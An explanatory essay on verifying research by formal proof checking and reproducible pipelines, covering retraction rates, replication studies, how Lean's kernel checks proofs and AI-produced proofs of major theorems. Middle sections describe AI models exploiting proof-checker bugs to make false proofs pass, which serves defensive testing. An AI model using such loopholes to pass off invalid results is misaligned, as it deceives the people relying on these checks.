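# Formal proof checking and reproducible pipelines as ways to verify research

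## What separates a result nobody has faulted from one that has been verified?

Formal proof checking and reproducible pipelines both use computers to test research results. In formal proof checking, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a language that software can read, and the software accepts or rejects each step. A reproducible pipeline bundles a study's data and code so that another person can rerun the analysis and compare the output with the published figures. Automated reanalysis, in which a program checks a study's numbers for signs of problems, is a related method that provides weaker evidence.

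Passing one of these checks is evidence for a particular result, whereas ordinary scholarly publishing relies on people to catch faults. Reviewers read a manuscript before publication, and readers who later find a mistake can press for a correction or a retraction, a notice that withdraws the paper. Both reviewers and readers miss some faults. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for locating errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance. A paper that nobody has faulted so far may therefore still be wrong.

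### Flagged, unflagged and verified

A flagged result has an error on the public record, for instance in a correction or a retraction notice. An unflagged result has no recorded error, either because it is correct or because nobody has found the fault. A verified result has passed a stated check, and anyone who calls a result "verified" has to name the check, because the word means little to readers who don't know what the check covered.

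One batch of papers includes verified results, flagged results and results that nobody has faulted. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Those results are verified, but only as they are stated in Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, relying on the news site Retraction Watch, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Those three are flagged, as are at least some of the 14 others that OpenAI revised for problems ranging from proofs to citations.

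Nobody has flagged errors in most of the remaining papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects the majority of the papers to turn out to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That is a sensible estimate for the group, but it doesn't help a reader judge a single manuscript, because the three faulty papers had no flagged errors on 6 October either.

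Few published papers are retracted. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) counted about 31,000 retracted works among more than 107 million from 1992 to 2021, or roughly 0.03%. For papers from 2021, the share was 0.12%. Yet independent research-integrity investigators have found flaws in hundreds of thousands of papers, according to a *Nature* report excerpted by Price (2025) in *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science*. Many faults that somebody has noticed therefore never lead to a retraction, and there are also faults that nobody has noticed.

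A paper can also have a clean record just because it is young. Venturini and colleagues estimate that the median delay between publication and retraction is about two years. The record can also depend on the publisher. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320.02 at Hindawi. Hindawi may well have published worse papers, but an eightyfold gap probably also reflects who looked for problems and what they did about them. The same study found that 98.3% of the 354 retractions at the computing society ACM related to one incident.

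In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many errors go unnoticed in machine learning papers. They built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 model and ran it on 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. They restricted it to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and left out matters of taste like novelty. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Most were minor, but 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers had at least one that was potentially substantive, such as an invalid proof.

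Human readers checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This figure deserves some caution because the readers also wrote the study, and they drew their sample from papers in which the checker had already reported a substantive mistake. But even if half of the substantive mistakes turned out to be false alarms, more than a tenth of the papers at leading venues would still contain one, while the retraction rate across science is around a tenth of a percent. The two rates measure different things, since many of these mistakes would call for a correction rather than a retraction, but that difference alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

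### Learning from known errors and unknown cases

Machine learning researchers call data like this positive-unlabeled. Positive-unlabeled learning means training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, on some examples whose class is known and others whose class is not. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, illustrate it with medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the diseases that the patient lacks. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have diabetes.

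For published research, the "positive" class is results with a known error, and all other results are unlabeled. An unlabeled paper may be sound, or it may contain an error that nobody has noticed. Bekker and Davis call it the "most naive" assumption to treat all unlabeled cases as sound, and they add that people often do so in practice because it lets them use standard methods.

Many methods assume that the labeled examples are drawn at random from their class, which here means that every faulty paper was equally likely to be flagged. Retractions are far from random. Most involve dishonesty or fraud, according to Retraction Watch, so honest mistakes are scarce among the examples. Bekker and Davis also describe cases in which the easy examples are the ones that get labeled, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. Subtle errors in research plausibly go unflagged too, since the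 faulty papers that most resemble good ones are the least likely to attract a complaint. A classifier trained on retractions could therefore learn to recognise the kind of paper that gets caught while remaining poor at recognising error.

You also can't tell from flags alone how common errors are. A flag rate of 0.12% would result if 0.12% of papers were faulty and readers caught every one, or if 12% were faulty and readers caught one in a hundred. Deciding between these possibilities requires a further assumption or outside information.

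The most helpful outside information would be a set of cases known to belong to the other class. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain that many developers quietly use such cases to tune their algorithms, although the problem as defined assumes none are available. They point out that anyone who has such cases can use ordinary supervised learning, which may work much better. In research, verified results are the natural candidates for this set, within the limits of whatever check they passed.

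### What a pass means for each check

A mathematician who wants a machine-checked proof writes it in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, whose core program, the kernel, ultimately accepts or rejects it. Readers then no longer have to trust the author. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally check every result on which new work depends, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A pass means that the formal statement follows from its stated assumptions. It does not show that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the written paper, or that the theorem is worth having. For example, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, notes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

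Re-execution, which applies to research that runs on data, means running a paper's code on its data and comparing the output with the published results. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout began pressing for it in the early 1990s, as the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recounts, because small mistakes in code can cause serious errors in reported results, and nobody can find those mistakes without the code. A match shows that the code produces the published numbers from the data. Invented data would also pass, as would a program with the wrong formula, since it returns the same wrong number every time.

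Automated reanalysis covers a looser collection of tools. One is a program by John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, that screens the baseline data of randomised controlled trials, such as patients' ages and weights before treatment. Random assignment should leave the groups alike apart from chance differences, so differences much larger or smaller than chance would produce are suspicious. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been 'deliberately falsified'* reports that he ran it on more than 5,000 trials and that more than 80 gave extreme values. Passing this check means only that the program did not find one particular kind of oddity in the baseline data, and the trial's main finding could still be wrong for many other reasons.

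### One average, checked three ways

An invented example shows how reproducibility, reanalysis and replication differ. A study of ten people reports that they slept an average of 8.0 hours a night. Its data file lists 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 17.

A second researcher runs the original code on the original data file and gets the same average, 8.0 hours, so the result is computationally reproducible. Another analyst doubts that anybody sleeps 17 hours a night, drops that entry and gets 7.0. This is a reanalysis, which uses the same data but makes a different, defensible choice about exclusions. Then a new team measures the sleep of ten other people and finds an average of 7.2. This is a replication, because the data are new. If someone had typed 17 for 7 in the original file, the true average for that group was 7.0, and the reproduction repeated the wrong figure.

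Researchers do not use these words consistently. The National Academies found that some communities use "reproducibility" for reusing an author's own data and code, while others use it for independent work with new data, and that each side calls the other activity "replicability". The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the Center's own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, and calls the state of the vocabulary "kind of a mess". Its revised terms match the usage in the sleep example, except that it uses "robustness" for what others call reanalysis.

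The distinction matters in practice because results that pass one test often fail another. SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, applied all three tests to papers from 2009 to 2018 in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the outcomes:

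- Of 143 papers whose analysis the teams tried to reproduce, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely.
- For 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data in their own way. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow band around the original result, although 74% reached the same conclusion.
- Of 164 papers that the teams tested on new data, 49% replicated.

These percentages come from different samples and criteria, so they don't form a ranking. More importantly, the measures were only weakly related to each other, so the fact that a paper's numbers reproduce is weak evidence that its finding would show up in new people.

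### Why a failure can mean so little

Passing a check and failing it seldom carry equal weight. A complete formal proof establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, but a failed attempt shows almost nothing, because the statement may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove, or the prover, human or machine, may have stopped trying. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to release the unsolved problems as well, and he has a good case if the aim is to judge the model. But the model's failure to prove a conjecture is almost no evidence that the conjecture is false. Showing that requires a proof of the opposite, which Lean can also check.

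Code can also fail to run without the finding being false, for example because a library has changed since the authors used it or because a file is missing. More often there is nothing to run, since SCORE found data available for only 24% of the 600 papers it assessed. Where authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% where the teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Authors who share may also be more careful, and the programme's figures can't rule that out. But rebuilding a dataset from a written description leaves so much room for wrong guesses that a mismatch may well be the checker's mistake. A mismatch is more worrying when the authors' own code, run on their own data, produces a different number from the one in the paper, because then something in the package is wrong, even if it takes more work to find out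 what.

The ambiguity is smaller with replication, but it doesn't vanish. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper on new data, reports a median power of 99.6%, so a typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original. Bad luck with small samples therefore explains few of the failures. The new participants may still have differed from the old in some important way. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research* observes that a failure to replicate can occasionally be useful for that reason, when it leads to the discovery of a new phenomenon.

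A failed proof attempt or a crashed script neither verifies a result nor identifies a fault in it. Screening tools, by contrast, are informative when they flag a problem but not when they report none. Bianchi and colleagues tested their own checker by planting 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of the errors and raised no objection to the other 40%.

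## How does a proof assistant check a proof, and how far can its acceptance be trusted?

If a proof assistant accepts a single contradiction, it can be made to accept any statement, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. This makes one such error far more serious than a miss by an error checker, which can still be useful if it misses 40% of planted mistakes. Designers of proof assistants therefore try to make acceptance depend on as little code as possible. A very small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how this works in Lean.

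### A small theorem in Lean

On paper the proof takes one line. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. Here is one way to write it in Lean:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
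```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if it equals 2 × k for some k. The theorem statement comes next. It takes two natural numbers, m and n, and two hypotheses, hm and hn, that m and n are even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, follows the colon.

Everything after the first `by` is the proof script, a series of commands that Lean users call tactics. The two `obtain` lines unpack the hypotheses into numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and `rw`, short for "rewrite", proves the equation by substituting for m and n and multiplying out. For example, if m = 6 and n = 10, then a = 3 and b = 5, so m + n is 16, which is twice a + b, or 8.

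The script is not yet the proof that the kernel checks. Lean runs the tactics, and they assemble a proof term, a single expression in Lean's underlying language. Without the details, the term for this theorem looks roughly like this:

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b) h))
```

Here h stands for a longer piece that proves m + n = 2 × (a + b).

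The term is a computer program. Programming languages give each value a type, such as "whole number" or "text". Lean also treats every proposition as a type, and every proof of it as a value of that type. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function whose inputs are the hypotheses, whose output type is the conclusion, and whose body is the proof. The theorem about even numbers is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. A false proposition such as "3 is even" is a type with no values, so nobody can write a term for it.

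The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking types. It works out the type of each part of the term and compares it with the type that the surrounding expression requires. For example, `Exists.intro` takes a number and a proof that the number satisfies the theorem's condition. If the number is a + b, the proof must show that m + n = 2 × (a + b), which h does. If the term used a × b instead, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it. The kernel also has to be able to compute, because two types can look different and match only after a calculation, as when one contains 2 + 2 and the other contains 4.

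Bugs in a tactic, however large it is, or mistakes in a script written entirely by an AI model should not affect correctness, because they lead either to an error message or to a term that the kernel rejects. *HOL Light*, a talk about the proof assistant of that name, states the same principle, that a prover becomes much more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code.

In practice, few people would write their own definition of evenness, because Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics for Lean, already defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. Mathlib also has a proof of this theorem. The kernel has checked every proof in Mathlib, but people still have to judge whether a definition such as that of "even" is right. Many people use Mathlib's definitions and prove familiar facts about them, which helps because a wrong definition would probably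 soon make some familiar fact unprovable.

### What a careful reader inspects

Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning, so users can sketch a long argument before filling in the steps. Users can also declare any statement an axiom, and the kernel will accept it without proof. For example, someone could declare Fermat's Last Theorem an axiom and then cite that axiom as the theorem's proof. The command `#print axioms` normally reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, even one declared thousands of files away. A `sorry` appears in the list as its own axiom.

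An ordinary theorem rests on at most three axioms, which come with Lean:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once somebody has grouped objects into classes by that relation.
- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that has one, without a rule for picking it.

Mathematicians routinely use equivalents of all three. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on a separate checker for Lean, cites Mario Carneiro's 2019 proof that Lean's logic is consistent as long as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, stays consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals (extremely large infinite sets) is added. Few mathematicians would worry about that assumption. But the proof is about the rules of the logic, and a program that implements them can still have bugs.

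A fourth entry in the list may mean that the author used `native_decide`. Some proofs depend on long calculations, which the kernel does slowly. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the result without having the kernel check it. The reader then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how this can fail. Using the AI model GPT-5.6, the company's researchers found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition in an extreme case. They used the mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof depended on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a repair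 for part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest five days later.

Reading the list of axioms is enough if the author is honest, but a dishonest author could include a program in the Lean file that runs while Lean processes it and interferes with what the reader sees. To address this, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, launched a tool called Comparator in June 2026. Lean FRO's *About* describes it as a sandboxed judge, meaning it runs the submitted code in isolation from the rest of the computer.

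To use Comparator, the person who wants a theorem writes a target file with the exact statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go. The submitter supplies a file with the proof. Comparator builds that file inside the sandbox and exports the resulting terms as plain data, which can't run any code. It then compares the proved statement and the definitions it uses with the target, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and has the kernel check the exported proof again. A submitter who redefined "even" to mean "any number" would fail, since the definition would no longer match. Somebody still has to check that the target file states the intended theorem.

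The exported data also lets anyone check a proof independently by writing another kernel that reads the same terms and applies the same rules. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in the programming language Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean. Its developers are also trying to prove it correct, and have already found one soundness bug in the process.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a false theorem. In the summer of 2026, several people found such bugs in Lean's kernel with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could use this bug, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug did not put users of Comparator at risk.

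The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add one when it's odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid and worked only because of the bug.

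Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The kernel had skipped a check on nested inductive types, which are data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition, so a person writing normal mathematics would not have run into the problem, but a program can send definitions straight to the kernel. The bad definition also survived export, so Comparator's users were exposed to the bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

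Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a new version the same day, but the false proof had already been public for three days, and the bug was older than that.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of Bailey's checker, nanoda. That version did perform the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was no longer in the current version. The file exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested a simpler explanation: AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs, so several were found around the same time.

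More repairs followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including those of Hulin and Kumar. Two of the five bugs affected people who relied on Comparator without a second kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds two more, along with a memory fault in the software the kernel runs on. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one of these with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two different false proofs. The table lists the cases where Lean's developers have indicated how other checkers performed.

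| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on nested inductive types | lean4lean had the same gap; nanoda didn't, but an older version accepted the Collatz file because of its own bug |
| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise some expressions that could stand for the type of propositions | Adding a checker such as nanoda gave protection |
| 21 August | Stored results made some comparisons depend on the order of earlier ones | nanoda rejected both false proofs |
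| 21 August | The kernel wrongly decided that certain terms were not propositions | nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug |
| 21 August | A counter overflow could corrupt the memory of Lean's runtime | nanoda doesn't use that runtime and was unaffected |

The bug that nanoda shared also needed more than one repair because an old copy of the faulty test remained in another part of Lean's kernel. On 14 September the developers released a version focused on the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that AI adversarial testing found three soundness issues, which probably overlap with the August ones, and describes extra defensive checks.

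None of this gives much reason to doubt ordinary work in Mathlib, because the false proofs needed strange input that a person writing normal mathematics is unlikely to produce by accident. There is more reason for doubt when an AI system tries thousands of variations until one passes, because the search may trigger a bug even if nobody intended to cheat.

### Smaller kernels, or more of them?

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. His post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, opens with the Collatz episode. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs in theirs. Paulson objects to Lean's design, in which the kernel directly handles complicated definitions, such as those of recursive data types. Isabelle's developers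 build the same things from simpler logic outside the kernel, so a bug in that code may cause a definition to fail but shouldn't produce a false theorem.

HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines of code, according to *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, which reports an attempt to prove those lines correct. Lean's kernel is many times longer.

HOL Light sends every inference through its kernel as it goes along and doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards. Lean instead produces a complete proof term, which a separate checker such as nanoda can examine later. A term that spelled out every step of every calculation would be impossibly large, so Lean's kernel does many of the calculations itself and needs more code to do them.

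Lean's history is good evidence for Paulson's view. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the life of Lean 3, the previous version. To make Lean 4 faster, the developers added built-in kernel support for arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and projections, which read one field from a structure. The 2026 bugs were largely in these additions. The Collatz bug involved nested inductive types, while nanoda's separate bug and the August bug that it shared with Lean both involved projections. The August release also replaced an outdated arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases. Lean 3's clean record may be partly due to fewer people, and no capable AI models, looking for bugs in it. Still, the 2026 bugs were largely where one would expect them from Paulson's argument.

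De Moura puts more weight on having several kernels. He argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz file needed a different bug in each of two programs. But he adds that users must keep both programs up to date. The Lean FRO has promised to invest in more independent checkers. Since April 2026 it has listed a public benchmark for them, the Lean Kernel Arena, among Lean's milestones.

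The cases from 2026 only partly support the usual argument for a second kernel, which is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had ported that part of the code from Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separate program in another language, still had one of the August bugs. Two programmers who implement the same difficult rule can easily make the same mistake, especially if one program serves as the model for the other. Checkers can also share underlying software. Lean4lean runs on Lean's own runtime, so it's a poor safeguard against a memory fault there.

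The Collatz file also shows that two checkers can fail together without having any bug in common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty but honest proof in a million, and that their failures are unrelated. Both will then accept the same faulty proof only once in a trillion cases. Someone searching for a false proof that passes has much better odds, because they only need a usable bug in each checker and a way to combine them. If each checker has a one in ten chance of containing such a bug, the chance that both do is one in a hundred, and a third checker lowers it to one in a thousand. Extra checkers are still well worth having, but they protect far less against a deliberate search than against honest errors, and any mistakes the checkers share weaken that protection further.

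These approaches are compatible, and Lean probably needs both. Moving features out of the kernel would leave fewer places for bugs, but it would be a major change to a system that a huge library already depends on. Anyone can already run several up-to-date checkers.

### Proofs too long for people to read

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how hard it was to check. Two months into the review of his 1993 version, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in eleven days. That proof is about 13 million lines long,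 more than five times the size of Mathlib.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the remaining statements and proofs, including 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. The agents reviewed one another's statements and caught several false ones early. Nobody has to read all of this to trust the theorem. Even if the agents had wrongly defined an advanced concept in the middle of the proof, the theorem would still hold as long as every step leading to it was valid. The theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can understand it in a minute.

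Anthropic reports that Lean's kernel accepted the proof, that the proof contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms, and that Comparator matched its statement to Mathlib's. The company also ran nanoda, and counts Comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers. This slightly overstates their independence, because only nanoda is a separate kernel; Comparator relies on Lean's own unless the user adds another. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a multi-year community effort to formalize the theorem, reviewed the result and said it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

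The checks of this proof appear to predate the fix for the bug that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel. According to Anthropic's timeline, the run finished on 17 August and the rechecks took place at about that time, but the fix came out on 21 August. This proof is very unlikely to depend on that bug, and anyone could settle the matter by running the public files through the patched checkers. Few mathematicians doubted the theorem anyway, because they already had Wiles's proof.

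The Riemann Hypothesis had no earlier proof to rely on. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of the points where this function equals zero are easy to find, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published about 17 million lines of Lean. The archive has about 175,000 source files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

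Alpöge's four-page note only outlines his argument, and he did not publish a full proof that people can read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge considered it unreadable. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's tools, a technique from calculus, doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's part of the argument and that his account of it "might make zero sense". He is relying on Lean to settle any doubt.

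A reader of this proof has more to inspect than in Fermat's case, because the statement involves the zeta function, which takes work to define. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of the function to Mathlib, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis. That statement was published the year before Alpöge's proof, so it can't have been adjusted to suit the proof. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers, which is some evidence that the definitions are correct.

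On 21 November, the day after the announcement, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint declaration of "full confidence" and describes the checks. The two groups exported the proof as inert data to keep any malicious code in the source files away from the checkers. They then ran Lean's official kernel, two checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and third-party tools in several programming languages.

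Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a better response to the summer's bugs than adding another unverified program, which would help only if its programmer made different mistakes, because it addresses whole classes of mistakes. Some assumptions remain. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logical system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the guarantee has to rest on something outside the logic that the checker implements. It also depends on the compiler and the hardware. But a false proof would now have to get past the official kernel, the verified checkers and the other tools, which makes a checking error an unlikely explanation for the result.

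The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative both have a stake in Lean's reputation, so a check by people with no such stake would be welcome. The public files make one possible. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 20 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

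## What errors has formalization found in published mathematics?

Formalizing a published proof means justifying every step to a proof assistant, including the steps that the paper called obvious. Timothy Chow recalled in a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that when the question came up there in 2014, nobody seemed to have a convincing example of a significant error found this way. By January 2020, when he wrote *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, he knew of two such examples.

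Formalization has since found more errors, and they vary a lot in severity. In the worst cases, the theorem is false. Sometimes the theorem is true but the published proof doesn't work, and sometimes the error is a local slip that a few lines can fix.

### A false lemma in the textbooks

Formalization doesn't seem to have shown any famous theorem to be false so far. It does find minor false statements, such as a lemma (a helper result) that fails in a case nobody uses. One example appears in a geometry paper by Gouëzel and Shchur (2018), *A Corrected Quantitative Version of the Morse Lemma*.

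A geodesic is a shortest path between two points. A quasi-geodesic is a path that may wander, and even jump, within limits set by two numbers, λ and C. If you follow it from time x to time y, the distance between your starting and ending positions must lie between |y − x|/λ − C and λ|y − x| + C. Roughly, λ limits the speed and C limits the size of a jump.

Jumps are awkward to work with, so geometers use a lemma that replaces a quasi-geodesic with a nearby path without jumps that has the same two ends and never moves faster than 2λ. The lemma fails, for example, when λ and C are both 1 and a path stands still for 0.1 units of time and then jumps a distance of 1, which the definition allows. A replacement path with a speed limit of 2 can cover only 0.2 in that time, so it can't reach the other end.

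Sébastien Gouëzel's version for the proof assistant Isabelle therefore requires the two ends to be at least 2C apart. If the distance D between the ends is at least 2C, then λ times the duration is at least D − C, which is at least D/2, so a speed of 2λ is enough to get from one end to the other.

Gouëzel and Shchur say that most mathematical texts overlook this assumption, and cite two books, from 1990 and 1999, as examples. The omission did no damage because the assumption holds wherever people apply the lemma.

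### True theorems with broken proofs

Gouëzel and Shchur wrote their paper to repair a more serious error. The Morse lemma concerns hyperbolic spaces, in which shortest paths spread apart much faster than on a flat plane. It says that a quasi-geodesic stays within a fixed distance of the shortest path between its ends, no matter how long the paths are. This isn't true on a flat plane. If you walk along two sides of a square instead of its diagonal, your route is only about 41% longer, but the corner gets further from the diagonal as the square grows.

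*A quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (Shchur, 2013) gave the fixed distance as Kλ²(C + δ), where K is a constant of about 37,723 and δ describes the space (a smaller δ means thinner triangles). Lowering K is the only possible improvement to this formula.

Gouëzel was building an Isabelle library on hyperbolic spaces when he noticed that an inequality on page 829 of Shchur's article points the wrong way. The proof has a decreasing sequence of numbers X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ and claims that

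Σ e^(−Xᵢ) (Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt.

The right-hand side is the area under the curve e^(−t), which is 1. Each term on the left is the area of a rectangle that stretches from Xᵢ to Xᵢ₋₁ and is as tall as the curve at Xᵢ. The curve slopes downwards and Xᵢ is the left end, so the rectangle is larger than the area under that part of the curve. The sum can be as large as you like. With X₀ = 10 and X₁ = 0, it equals 10.

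A referee who has seen hundreds of sums bounded by integrals could easily accept this bound without checking it. To formalize the step in Isabelle, Gouëzel would have had to prove the inequality, which is impossible.

The gap went uncorrected for nearly six years, from the article's online publication on 4 December 2012 until he and Shchur wrote their correction in September 2018. By then, other mathematicians had started to build on the article. *Large-scale sublinearly Lipschitz geometry of hyperbolic spaces* (2018), for example, uses one of its estimates. That estimate was sound, and Gouëzel and Shchur still rely on a version of it.

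Gouëzel and Shchur replaced the bad step with a more involved argument, and Isabelle accepted the whole proof. The Journal of Functional Analysis, which had published the original, published their correction on 17 June 2019 (Gouëzel and Shchur 2019). Shchur's theorem was true, and the repair strengthened it by lowering the constant from about 37,723 to 92. If λ is 2 and both C and δ are 1, the bound on the distance drops from about 302,000 to 736. Gouëzel and Shchur give the proof assistant much of the credit for this improvement, because they could tighten a number in one part of the proof and immediately see whether another part broke.

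Some proofs are harder to fix. In an Isabelle mailing list discussion with Paulson and others about errors that formalization had exposed, Manuel Eberl pointed to a published proof that had no easy repair. The eventual solution was to prove a stronger statement, with a much more complicated proof.

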